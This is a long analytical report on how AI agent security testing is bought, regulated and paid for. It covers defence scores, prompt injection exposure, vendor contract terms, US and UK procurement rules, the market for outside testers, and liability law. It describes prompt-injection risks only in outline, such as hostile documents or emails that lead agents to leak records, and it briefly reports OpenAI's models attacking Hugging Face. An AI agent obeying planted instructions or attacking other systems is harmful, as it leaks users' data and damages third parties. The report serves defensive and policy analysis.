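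An agent gets up to three points for each of five kinds of defence: filtering inputs, isolating the agent from other systems, restricting its actions, filtering outputs and monitoring. A defence gets three points only if there is evidence that outsiders can check, such as published research or open code. It can get two points if the vendor documents it in detail, and one if reviewers only infer it from the product's design.

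Neelou and colleagues found that 83% of claimed defences had no independent verification. The review didn't test whether those defences work. Neelou explains in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* that independent verification means evidence from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents. A vendor that paid for an excellent test but showed the report only to customers would still count as unverified.

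The figure is better evidence about the early part of a purchase, when buyers compare products using public information. It suggests that the information asymmetry in Akerlof's argument is large at that stage. The asymmetry might be even larger across the whole market, because the review left out agents with too little public security evidence to score.

The review also found almost no relationship between a vendor's certificates and its agent's defences. The researchers excluded monitoring from this comparison because an agent needs a certificate to get full marks for it. The finding fits what most certificates cover, but the scoring could hide a real relationship, because large vendors with many certificates may also have good defences that they keep confidential, and the review gives little credit for those.

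A buyer who relies on the scores could favour a less tested product. An agent's score for exposure to attack gets worse when researchers publish a successful attack on it, so an agent that nobody has studied avoids this penalty. Neelou and colleagues warn buyers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked for weaknesses. This way of scoring also gives vendors one more reason to keep bad test results private.

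Nearly every buyer has reason to ask about prompt injection. Of the 100 agents, 98 had access to private data, took in content from outsiders and could send information out or take actions. In such an agent, a single hostile document can cause a leak.

### Tools that employees buy themselves

Some AI tools never go through a company's purchasing process. A programmer can subscribe to a coding agent with a credit card and start using it the same day, without a questionnaire, a pilot or a negotiated contract. The company's usual protections, such as central logins and monitoring of outgoing data, may not cover the tool either.

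Neelou and colleagues found that coding agents and computer agents, which operate a computer on the user's behalf, were the two kinds of agent most exposed to attack and had the weakest defences. Employees typically adopt these tools on their own. Office assistants and agents that run whole business processes, which companies usually buy centrally, were among the best defended. The researchers conclude that how an agent enters a company predicts its risk better than any property of the underlying model.

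This doesn't show that purchasing departments made the office products safer. A coding agent has to run code to be useful, so it would be riskier no matter who bought it. Many of the well-defended agents also inherited their protections from older business software. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare similar agents that came into companies in different ways.

A company that improves its purchasing process may still not cover its riskiest tools. It also has little influence over the vendors of those tools, because they sell thousands of small subscriptions and would lose little revenue if one programmer who asked for a test report went elsewhere.

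### What the contracts contain

Standard contracts for AI models mostly make the customer responsible for checking the product instead of guaranteeing it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its use, including whether a person should review them. This is reasonable up to a point, since Anthropic can't know what every customer will build. But a retailer that buys from a vendor that builds on Anthropic's model may assume that one of the other two companies has done the evaluation.

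The contract can also limit how a customer tests. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars customers from bypassing the service's protective measures or safety mitigations, and Anthropic's terms forbid reverse engineering. The companies have good reasons for these rules, because they can't easily tell a tester from an attacker, but trying to get past protections is part of a red teamer's job. If a tester attacks an agent built on OpenAI's model, it may be unclear whether the attack targets the vendor's own safeguards or OpenAI's. A careful buyer would get written permission from the vendor and have the vendor check its agreement with the model developer.

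If something goes wrong, the customer can usually recover only a limited amount. ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Limitation of Liability Cap* that Anthropic's terms cap total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. It found similar clauses on 285 of the 352 platforms it covers. Its *OpenAI Business Terms* describes the same 12-month limit for OpenAI, but a language model wrote that summary and nobody checked it.

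Such a cap can easily be too low to change a vendor's decision about testing. In the earlier example, an incident costs the vendor $500,000, and the test pays for itself only if that loss exceeds about $840,000. If the retailer pays $100,000 a year and is the only customer affected, a 12-month cap raises the vendor's possible loss to $600,000. The cap would have to be about $340,000, more than three years of fees, to make the test worthwhile. If an incident affects several customers, the vendor could owe each of them up to that customer's cap, so a vendor with a popular product has more reason to test.

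Some contracts also include an indemnity, a promise to cover claims that other people make against the customer. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, the indemnity for outputs covers intellectual property claims, which would help a customer accused of publishing someone else's text but not one whose agent leaked personal data. OpenAI offers beta services "as-is" and without any indemnity, so a company that adopts a new feature early takes on more of the risk when there is least evidence about how robust the feature is.

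### US federal purchasing rules

The US government is large enough to ask for different terms. The White House's budget office (OMB) sets AI purchasing rules for most federal agencies in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also known as M-25-22. The rules apply to contracts that began with a request issued around the end of September 2025 or later, and to older contracts renewed after that date.

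Agencies must test vendors' proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Contracts must also let agencies evaluate a system regularly after purchase, for instance every three or six months. The vendor must either provide the access and time needed for these tests or run them itself. If the vendor runs them, the agency must monitor them closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

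An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use its own data and should keep the data hidden from the vendor, so that the vendor can't tune its product to the test. Such an evaluation is clearly better than a questionnaire, which a vendor can pass by describing its product well.

However, OMB also wants the test data to be as close as possible to the data in actual use. Such data works well for finding ordinary errors, including those caused by typing mistakes or bad scans if the agency's real documents contain them, but less well for testing against attacks, which are rare in ordinary data and may not exist yet. An agency can add hostile inputs to its evaluation, but M-25-22 doesn't require it to, so it could follow the rules carefully and end up with a good accuracy evaluation and no adversarial testing.

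The rules have other gaps. The word "practicable" leaves the decision to an agency that may be short of time or expertise. The rules also don't cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies, or common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before introducing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also asks agencies to consider requiring advance notice of new AI features. These optional terms address the problem of test results going out of date.

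A later OMB memo, M-26-04 from December 2025, concerns political neutrality and accuracy in language models. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, vendors must supply documents that describe the model's training, its risks and its scores on accuracy and bias benchmarks. The Pentagon followed in October 2026 with templates for its own contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that vendors may have to disclose the filters and instructions they add to another company's model. A red team could use this information to plan attacks, but the rules do not require vendors to test their models that way.

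### The new clause from the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, issued a contract clause for language models in September 2026, effective 19 October. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government can run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time. An agency could use these assessments to test for prompt injection, but whether it does will depend on its staff and budget.

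The clause is more specific about changes to the model. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists a requirement for 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model. Many tests in the Singapore pilot took two to four weeks, so 30 days is just long enough for a new test if the agency has already agreed on the scope and hired the testers. According to FedScoop, the vendor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance, which is enough time to rerun a saved set of attacks but hardly enough to design new ones.

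Vendors can tell buyers only what they know about a model. When a developer withdraws a model, the vendor has five business days after hearing of it to tell the government. The Legal 500 points out that vendors remain responsible for meeting the clause's requirements even if they don't control the model. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, written about an earlier draft, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to a government department but gets its model under a standard online agreement it can't negotiate. Such a company may be unable to make the developer give notice or permit a test.

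Vendors also have to vet the subcontractors that handle government data. They can use signed statements, audits and existing certificates as evidence, so at this step the government relies on much the same documents as the retailer does.

MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a system that searches for information or takes several steps before answering must provide a summary of the steps it records. This would make testing easier, because testers could use the summary after a successful attack to see where the system went wrong. They often can't do this with products that log very little.

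A private buyer can copy the more useful parts of these rules. The retailer could ask for permission to attack a copy of the customer-service agent that contains invented records, and for 30 days' notice before the vendor changes the model or gives the agent new abilities. It could also reserve the right to stay on the old version, as long as the model developer still offers it, until the new one passes the retailer's own tests. A small retailer may not get all of this, but permission to test is probably the easiest to get because it requires little from the vendor.

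### British plans

In November 2024 the British government announced AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool that helps companies check whether they follow basic good practice. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*, the government planned to build the tool into its purchasing policy in the medium term, partly to encourage private companies to adopt assurance.

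A startup can complete a self-assessment without paying for a test, so the government would not exclude small vendors from its contracts. The tool might also prompt a vendor to notice that it has never tested its product. But a vendor that assesses itself can't give buyers the credible signal that Akerlof's argument requires, and the tool covers how the company is organised, not how the product behaves. DSIT's focus groups suggest a reason to prefer something simple. Members of the public didn't always want to understand AI assurance in depth and looked for familiar brands, word of mouth or a certification mark, and busy purchasing officers may well do the same.

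### Whether these demands have changed what vendors do

Customers' requests can lead to certificates, as they did for one person Mink and colleagues interviewed. There is much less evidence that customers' demands have led vendors to run robustness tests they would otherwise have skipped. Perplexity's test of Comet and the Singapore pilot show that vendors sometimes pay for tests or spend staff time on them, but neither shows that a customer made them do so.

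In the case of the GSA clause, the best-documented influence is that of vendors on the buyer. According to Mondaq, the first draft, in March 2026, would have overridden vendors' commercial terms and stopped AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the second draft let vendors withhold trade secrets from the documentation they had to provide. After more than 75 further comments, the GSA narrowed the clause again. According to The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final version generally applies only where a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying.

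Some of these changes were sensible. A rule that forbids refusals could have made products less robust, since tests often check whether a product refuses harmful requests. The government also gained broader power to suspend models. The June draft allowed a suspension only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, and the final clause has no such limit.

Even a very large customer can't always get the terms it wants. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon demanded that an AI vendor accept any lawful use of its system without safety restrictions. The vendor refused, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk and removed it from the GSA's main list of approved suppliers. That dispute was about how the government could use the model, and a vendor would probably agree more readily to a test. But standard terms can also stay the same for government buyers. An agreement with OpenAI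 that the reseller Carahsoft publishes for federal purchases contains the same ban on bypassing safety measures as the ordinary version.

The GSA clause has been in force for less than two months, so it is too early to judge its results. M-25-22 has applied to new contracts for more than a year, so some agencies should now have results from tests before a purchase and from later evaluations. Those records could show whether vendors fixed the problems agencies found, and whether they made the same fixes for private customers.

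## The market for outside testers

A company that wants an outside test has to choose among sellers who offer very different work under similar names. The vendor of the customer-service agent from the earlier examples might get offers from four kinds of firm.

| Seller | What it usually delivers | What the buyer may not get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist AI testing firm | Test cases written for the product, failure rates, suggested fixes | Knowledge of the buyer's industry |
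| Consultancy | A review of risks, policies and responsibilities | Anyone trying to make the product fail |
| Security company | Attacks on the product and the systems around it, with a list of weaknesses | Tests of natural changes, such as bad scans or mixed languages |
| Seller of automated tools | Thousands of standard attacks that the buyer can rerun after each update | Attacks written for this particular product |

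Suppose the vendor gets two offers (the prices are invented). One firm will run 5,000 standard attacks with an automated tool for $15,000. Another will have two people spend three weeks attacking the agent for $60,000. The number of attacks is a poor guide to how many flaws they will find, so the automated offer isn't necessarily more testing for less money.

In the financial example, if an incident would cost the vendor $1.5 million and the specialists find 70% of serious flaws, their test has an expected gain of $55,500. The automated test is the better purchase only if it finds more than about 43% of serious flaws. Neither seller is likely to know its own percentage, because nobody knows how many flaws a product has.

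In 2022, the CDEI, then the British government's centre for data ethics, reported in its *Industry temperature check* that organisations struggled to choose between testers and auditors because they might use different metrics and techniques. An AI vendor can reduce this problem by giving every bidder the same robustness claim to test. It can then ask how many attempts they will make, who will write the attacks, what access they need and whether the price includes a retest.

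### The size of the British market

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country. They employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in from others.

Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, and DSIT classed the other 33 as in-house adopters. The specialists were mostly small and contributed about £360 million, an average of £4.3 million each. An earlier government study had found 17 specialists. DSIT takes the increase as evidence of rapid growth, though some of it could come from a more thorough search.

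DSIT suggests that developers are the largest group because they can see how models work. But a vendor may not want a competing developer to look for weaknesses in its product. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups also said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

The £1.01 billion covers advice, training and help with procedures as well as technical tools, and DSIT gives no separate figure for robustness testing. The number of firms is also uncertain. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives 524 firms in its foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in its introduction, without explaining the difference. The smaller number may leave out foreign companies that sell in Britain.

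Forecasts vary much more. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, which describes an analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics for DSIT, estimates that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing about as fast as in the previous five years. That means growth of roughly 18% a year for 11 years from £1.01 billion in 2024, which is a lot to assume from five years of data on a young market.

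The roadmap gives £18.8 billion for the same year if the country removes barriers to AI adoption, but it doesn't explain how the government arrived at this figure. Reaching it would take growth of about 30% a year. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) forecasts a global market of $276 billion by 2030, but this includes technologies for security, authentication and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). A testing firm can't use any of these forecasts to work out how many robustness tests it will sell.

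DSIT also compared the market's turnover with what customers might spend, and found a gap of between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. The wide range shows that demand is very uncertain. The estimate counts possible spending, so it includes companies that have no plans to buy anything.

### Why the market is smaller than it could be

Frontier Economics blames four market failures: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. The roadmap lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as obstacles. The two lists overlap a good deal.

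Akerlof's argument about hidden quality applies to tests as well as products. A buyer who can't tell a skilled tester from a careless one has little reason to pay more for skill. According to the roadmap, buyers can't easily judge the quality of existing AI assurance certificates, and none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service.

The roadmap also warns that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT had earlier described the same World Privacy Forum research more carefully, as counting tools that "mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic metrics, so some may only have mentioned one.

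Outside testers also lack information. Developers know far more about their models than outside firms do, and a firm can't easily build good tests for models it can't access.

A test has positive externalities when it benefits people who don't pay for it, such as the retailer's customers in the earlier example. Other vendors that use the same model could also benefit if they hear about an attack the testers found.

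Uncertainty discourages both buyers and sellers. Companies told CDEI that they hesitated to invest in techniques that might not fit future regulations. A testing firm that spends a year building tools for chatbots takes a similar risk, because its customers may switch to agents that can take actions. According to the roadmap, market incentives to invest in new methods are also weak, and testers and developers have few places to do research together.

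A coordination failure occurs when everyone would gain from a common approach but nobody gains much by adopting it first. If all testers reported attack success in the same way, buyers could compare them. A firm that changes its reports alone bears the expense, and its customers still have no comparable reports from other firms. In DSIT's survey of business leaders, 31% named the lack of international standard terms as a barrier, and 26% named the lack of clear definitions in Britain.

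The shortage of skilled people is the only obstacle in the roadmap that doesn't closely match a market failure. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms train AI auditors themselves because relevant courses are expensive and often impractical. Small firms find it especially hard to attract and keep staff. In robustness testing, the scarcest people are probably those who can write new attacks, because AI developers also want to hire them.

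### Evidence from defence buyers

Organisations in defence and security have strong reasons to test AI, since a failure could kill people or lead to a wrongful conviction. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026), by Karner, Knack and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, examines how these organisations test AI. It draws on published guidance and 15 interviews with government representatives and industry providers, held between August and October 2025.

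Organisations with more technical expertise tended to do their own testing. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there were few outside testers, so they built their own processes and now use outside tools only for specialised tasks. The armed forces lack staff and secure computing, and several interviewees considered outside services critical for them. The police paid the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

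Interviewees also wanted outside testers because they didn't want vendors to evaluate their own products. Some thought buying tests would be cheaper than building test facilities, at least in the short term.

Organisations found tests hard to buy. Interviewees used "assurance" to mean anything from narrow technical tests to a whole compliance process. Without certification, government buyers struggled to judge which providers were good and often adapted an in-house process instead. Some organisations assumed that any system they had bought was already assured. Because of secrecy, police forces couldn't describe their needs to the whole market, so they kept returning to the same few vetted companies.

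Testing firms complained that they often couldn't see training data or learn how the customer would use a system. They also said short contracts gave them little reason to develop a service, since the work might end after a pilot. Some firms concentrated on the most advanced AI, while their customers needed tests of more ordinary systems.

One interviewee proposed that the government set the criteria and thresholds, that contractors and other providers test against them, and that the government then check the results itself or through a third party. This would keep vendors from choosing their own thresholds. It would also require buyers who know enough to set them, and the study found that many don't.

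Fifteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and an ordinary retailer doesn't need testers with security clearances. But in 2022, CDEI found some of the same difficulties in civilian companies. Recruitment firms, for instance, sometimes assumed that the supplier of an AI tool had already done the necessary checks.

### What testers are not allowed to see

A company can hire a good tester and then withhold information the tester needs. The roadmap lists five kinds of useful information: the limits of the system's intended use, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the process for monitoring and changing it, and documents about how the company manages it. Few tests need all five. A red team testing an AI agent can do without most of the governance documents, but it will waste days if nobody explains which tools the agent can use.

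Companies hold information back because it is commercially confidential, because they care more about meeting a delivery date, or because they don't realise how risky their system is. Some fear revealing more than the test requires, which could create a security risk. Others never kept the records in a form they could hand over.

For the most sensitive material, the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where an outsider can evaluate a model while its secrets stay private. Brundage and colleagues suggest a simpler option, which is to let only part of the audit team see certain information, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A vendor that rents its model from another company could use the same arrangement for its own instructions and logs.

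### How long a result stays valid

Suppose a test takes three weeks and the vendor makes an important change to its agent every eight weeks. Even if testers start on the day of each change, the vendor has an up-to-date report for only five weeks out of eight. If it pays for one test a year, it has an up-to-date report for only five weeks out of 52. This assumes that every change makes the old result useless, which is too strict for a small edit to the agent's instructions but reasonable for a new model or a new permission.

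A result can also go out of date without any change to the product if someone publishes a better attack. A useful report therefore has to state the product version and permissions tested, the test date, and the events that should trigger a new test.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors periodically conduct thorough reviews of aspects of a company that change slowly, such as its safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest.

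Customers don't seem to want much monitoring after release. *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, reports that it is the assurance service customers request least. One likely reason is that a launch or sale requires a document on a particular day, and few people ask for the document again once the product is in use.

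### Weak attacks and paying clients

A poor tester can make a product look better than a good tester would. In CAISI's tests, for instance, a tester who used only the existing attacks would have written a far more favorable report. A vendor that compares only the reports may see the weaker tester's findings as better news.

The vendor can check how thorough testers are by giving them a copy of the agent with, say, ten planted flaws, such as a disabled filter or an overly broad permission. If the testers find seven, they probably find around 70% of flaws like those. They may do worse on unknown flaws, which tend to be harder to find.

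A business can also hire two teams and compare their lists to estimate how many flaws both missed. If one team finds eight flaws, the other finds ten, and four appear on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's flaws. Its ten are therefore perhaps half of all the flaws, which gives a total of about 20. The teams found 14 between them, leaving about six. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Two teams also cost twice as much, so this makes sense only for products that could do serious damage.

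How tough a tester the client wants depends on why it is paying for the test. A vendor that wants to find flaws before its customers do has good reason to hire the toughest testers it can afford, while one that wants a report to show to buyers would prefer a lenient tester. Testers who depend on repeat business have a reason to be lenient.

A vendor can benefit from buying several tests and publishing only a pass, even if every tester is honest. Suppose a fragile product has a 30% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the vendor buys three independent tests, it has about a 66% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. Buyers could avoid this problem by asking for the results of every test in the past year, although they would have to trust the vendor's answer.

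Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods when people move between audit firms and the companies they audit, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, vendors could pay into a common fund whose managers choose the tester. The fund would still need a way to remove bad testers, and it would add a step before a launch that may already be late.

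### The 2026 study of audit requirements

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published the most detailed list so far of what a robustness audit should include. They selected 74 academic studies from 2,890 search records, using criteria for relevance and quality. They derived 43 requirements from these studies and asked practitioners how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each one.

To address these weaknesses, audits should have a policy on access and an independent reviewer, and they should be repeated when the data, users, attacks, model or operating conditions change. If one testing method isn't enough, auditors should add others. They should also report the tool and version they used, its main settings and its known limitations, which would make reports much easier to compare.

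The researchers invited all 1,720 suitable people they found on GitHub and LinkedIn. They received 143 responses (8.3%) and kept 128. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. Of the 43 requirements, 41 had strong support, which the researchers defined as agreement from at least 75% of respondents, and the other two had ordinary support.

The survey measured agreement with the requirements and doesn't show that audits that meet them find more flaws or prevent more incidents. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real robustness audits. Agreement was also easy to give, because respondents rated each requirement separately without having to choose between them. Few people would object to checking test data for errors, but a small vendor with $30,000 has to decide which checks to leave out. People who work on robustness and took the time to answer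 may also be keener on audits than those who would pay for them.

The written comments led to a 44th requirement. Two respondents pointed out that AI products depend on other companies' models, data and services, which auditors often can't examine. The new requirement asks auditors to identify these dependencies, assess what would happen if one failed or changed, and explain how the lack of access limits their conclusion. This could be the most relevant requirement for many vendors, but it is the only one the respondents didn't rate.

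Trying a method on real products would provide better evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, 2026) describes interviews with experts and early tests of a broader assurance framework, including one on a tool in a public agency. The framework identified problems specific to the systems under review. A stronger study would give two groups of testers the same products with known flaws, let only one group use the requirements, and count the flaws each group finds.

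### Proposed remedies

The British government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying the people who do it, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. For the near term, it chose professional certification or registration. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) examines this approach and notes earlier arguments that a recognised profession would give consumers and regulators more confidence.

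A certificate would help a purchasing officer exclude people with no relevant training, but it wouldn't help much if the vendor gave a well-qualified tester two days and no access to the logs. A certificate is more useful if testers can lose it. Partnership on AI recommends that professional associations vet applicants, investigate complaints and remove members when appropriate.

Certifying a process is harder when the process has to change often. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the cost deters many firms. A certificate for a fixed method of attacking AI agents might be out of date by the time it was issued.

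Accreditation would show that someone had checked a testing firm's competence and impartiality. But UKAS can only accredit firms against existing standards, and there are few for AI. Its pilot covers bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, so accreditation through the pilot doesn't show that a firm can attack a product. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would supervise auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. That seems worthwhile for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it would be a lot of oversight for a $60,000 test.

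Shared test methods would do the most to make testers' offers comparable. The British Standards Institution already sells a service that checks algorithms, models and datasets, and it uses a series of technical standards to keep its results consistent. Testers could agree on how to count attempted and successful attacks while keeping some attacks secret so that vendors can't prepare for them. This would cost little, and testers could do it before a new profession is established.

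Even skilled testers can't ensure their own access and independence. A standard contract could help by listing the information a tester will receive and preventing the client from altering the findings. Vendors have little reason to accept such terms unless their customers insist, and Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that securing access may take more direct action by policymakers.

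Public subsidies can address the externality. In the original financial example, a subsidy of a little over $28,500, just under half the price of the test, would make testing worthwhile for the company. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested subsidies to encourage the use of certification schemes. Any subsidy would need some check on test quality, or it would mostly pay for the cheapest tests that qualify.

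### The British measures at the end of 2026

British policy has moved slowly. Companies told CDEI in 2022 that they wanted certification or accreditation for testers. In November 2024, DSIT promised a roadmap by the end of that year, but the government published it only in September 2025.

The roadmap's main measure, a consortium to develop the profession, started work in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it, and the trade association techUK leads its industry group. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists three tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information testers need from clients. Certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditors. The consortium is only about halfway through its first year, so a certificate is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

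The government also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications planned for spring 2026. The fund equals about 1% of the value DSIT estimated the industry adds in a year. It is for new ways to assess highly capable AI, so it won't pay for an ordinary vendor's test, but it could make later tests cheaper if it produces tools other firms can use.

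## Liability and insurance

Better testers make little difference to a vendor that expects others to bear most of the cost of a failure. In the worked example, a test pays for itself only if an incident costs the company more than about $840,000, but outsiders suffer three-quarters of the harm. Courts can order the company to compensate them for some of it. If the company is insured, its insurer may pay instead, and the company's reason to test then depends on what the insurer requires in return for coverage.

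### Negligence and strict liability

In a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused a loss that the law compensates. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In the worked example, the test and the expected repairs cost $70,500 and prevent $126,000 of expected harm to outsiders, so skipping the test would be negligent under the formula.

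Under strict liability, which many countries apply to defective products, the injured person has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness. The table shows the company's expected costs in the worked example. It assumes that every victim with a valid claim receives full compensation and that a court accepts the test as reasonable care.

| Rule | Cost without a test | Cost with a test | Gain from testing |
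| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders receive nothing | $60,000 | $88,500 | −$28,500 |
| Negligence, if the court expects a test | $240,000 | $88,500 | $151,500 |
| Strict liability | $240,000 | $142,500 | $97,500 |

A company gains most from testing under a negligence rule, because a careful company doesn't have to compensate anyone harmed by a flaw its testers missed. The same rule gives it a reason to buy the cheapest test that a court would accept. Under strict liability, the company has to pay even for harm caused by flaws its testers missed, so it has more reason to care how good they are.

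Victims usually recover much less than this. Suppose 40% of the outsiders' losses fall on people who find out which company was responsible, half of those people make a claim, and they recover 60% of their losses on average. The company then pays for 12% of the outsiders' losses, and under either rule it would still lose money by testing. If the victim is a customer, a liability cap in the contract may reduce the payment further.

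Even a well-known company can struggle to get compensation. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Hugging Face had little leverage after OpenAI's models attacked it in July, because the two companies had no contract. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed by the time the paper appeared in September.

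In Britain, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove negligence, because the law mostly treats such systems as services or digital content rather than products. Allen takes this from an Ada Lovelace Institute study, which also found that the AI industry has no settled standard of care. A claimant therefore has to persuade the court that the company should have tested the system, and probably needs an expert to explain which test it should have run.

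### Air Canada and Wolf River Electric

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

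The Air Canada ruling helps other claimants because it treats a chatbot's answer like any other information from the company, although it doesn't bind other courts. But a $60,000 test costs as much as roughly 100 such awards, and few passengers will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Air Canada could have tested for this error much more cheaply by asking the chatbot about each fare rule in several ways and comparing the answers with the written policy.

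A pending case against Google involves far more money. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the solar company. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Wolf River claims that customers cancelled contracts, that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024, and that Google owes it more than $110 million. No court has yet decided whether Google is liable.

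If Wolf River won a tenth of that amount, Google would owe enough to pay for more than 180 tests at $60,000 each. An ordinary test might have missed the error, since a few hundred random searches are unlikely to include a particular solar company. Testers would do better to focus on statements that could ruin a business, such as claims about lawsuits or fraud. Under American defamation law, a private claimant generally has to show at least negligence, so both Google's checks before the error and its response after learning of it could matter.

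### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends strict product liability to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. If a country is late, people there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company until the national law takes effect. A vendor that sells across the EU could therefore face old rules in one country and new ones in another.

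Several of the new rules make test records more valuable. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and if the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The vendor can try to rebut these presumptions, but it will have little evidence to offer without test results.

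A vendor can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be unlikely to work for an ordinary prompt injection, since security researchers have published many such attacks. The vendor also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce, which is a reason to retest after updating.

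However, the directive covers a narrow range of losses. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. They also can't claim for property they use only for professional purposes, or for data they use professionally, even if they also use it privately. Neither the Air Canada passenger nor Wolf River would have had a claim under the directive, and someone whose record leaked would have to use data protection law instead. The directive therefore gives the maker of a home robot a much stronger reason to test than it gives the vendor of a customer-service agent.

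Andrea Bertolini, a law professor whom Allen quotes, argues that the reform keeps the limitations that made the original 1985 directive largely ineffective. That directive led to few cases and even fewer successful claims. The new disclosure rules could improve on this record, but injured people still have to find a lawyer and decide that a claim is worth the trouble. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people harmed by AI prove negligence, but withdrew it in 2025.

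### When a test report helps the other side

Company lawyers sometimes worry that a test report will become evidence against the company. Suppose testers warn a vendor that hostile emails can extract customer records, the vendor launches its agent anyway, and a record leaks. The report is then evidence that the vendor knew about the danger. That evidence makes negligence much easier to prove, and in many American states it can support punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation. California makes a similar argument about OpenAI's experiments in its complaint against the company.

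If the vendor fixes the flaw and has the testers check the repair, the same report helps its defence because it shows that the vendor looked for problems and acted on what it found. This holds even if an attacker later gets in another way. A company that would ignore a bad result has good reason to fear the report, but it would also gain little from testing.

Liability is harder to judge when a vendor fixes some of the weaknesses found in testing but not all of them. If a report lists 40 weaknesses, the vendor fixes 35, and one of the other five causes an incident, the claimant's lawyer will quote the report. The vendor's best response is a note written before the launch that explains why the vendor considered the weakness minor and what it did to limit the damage.

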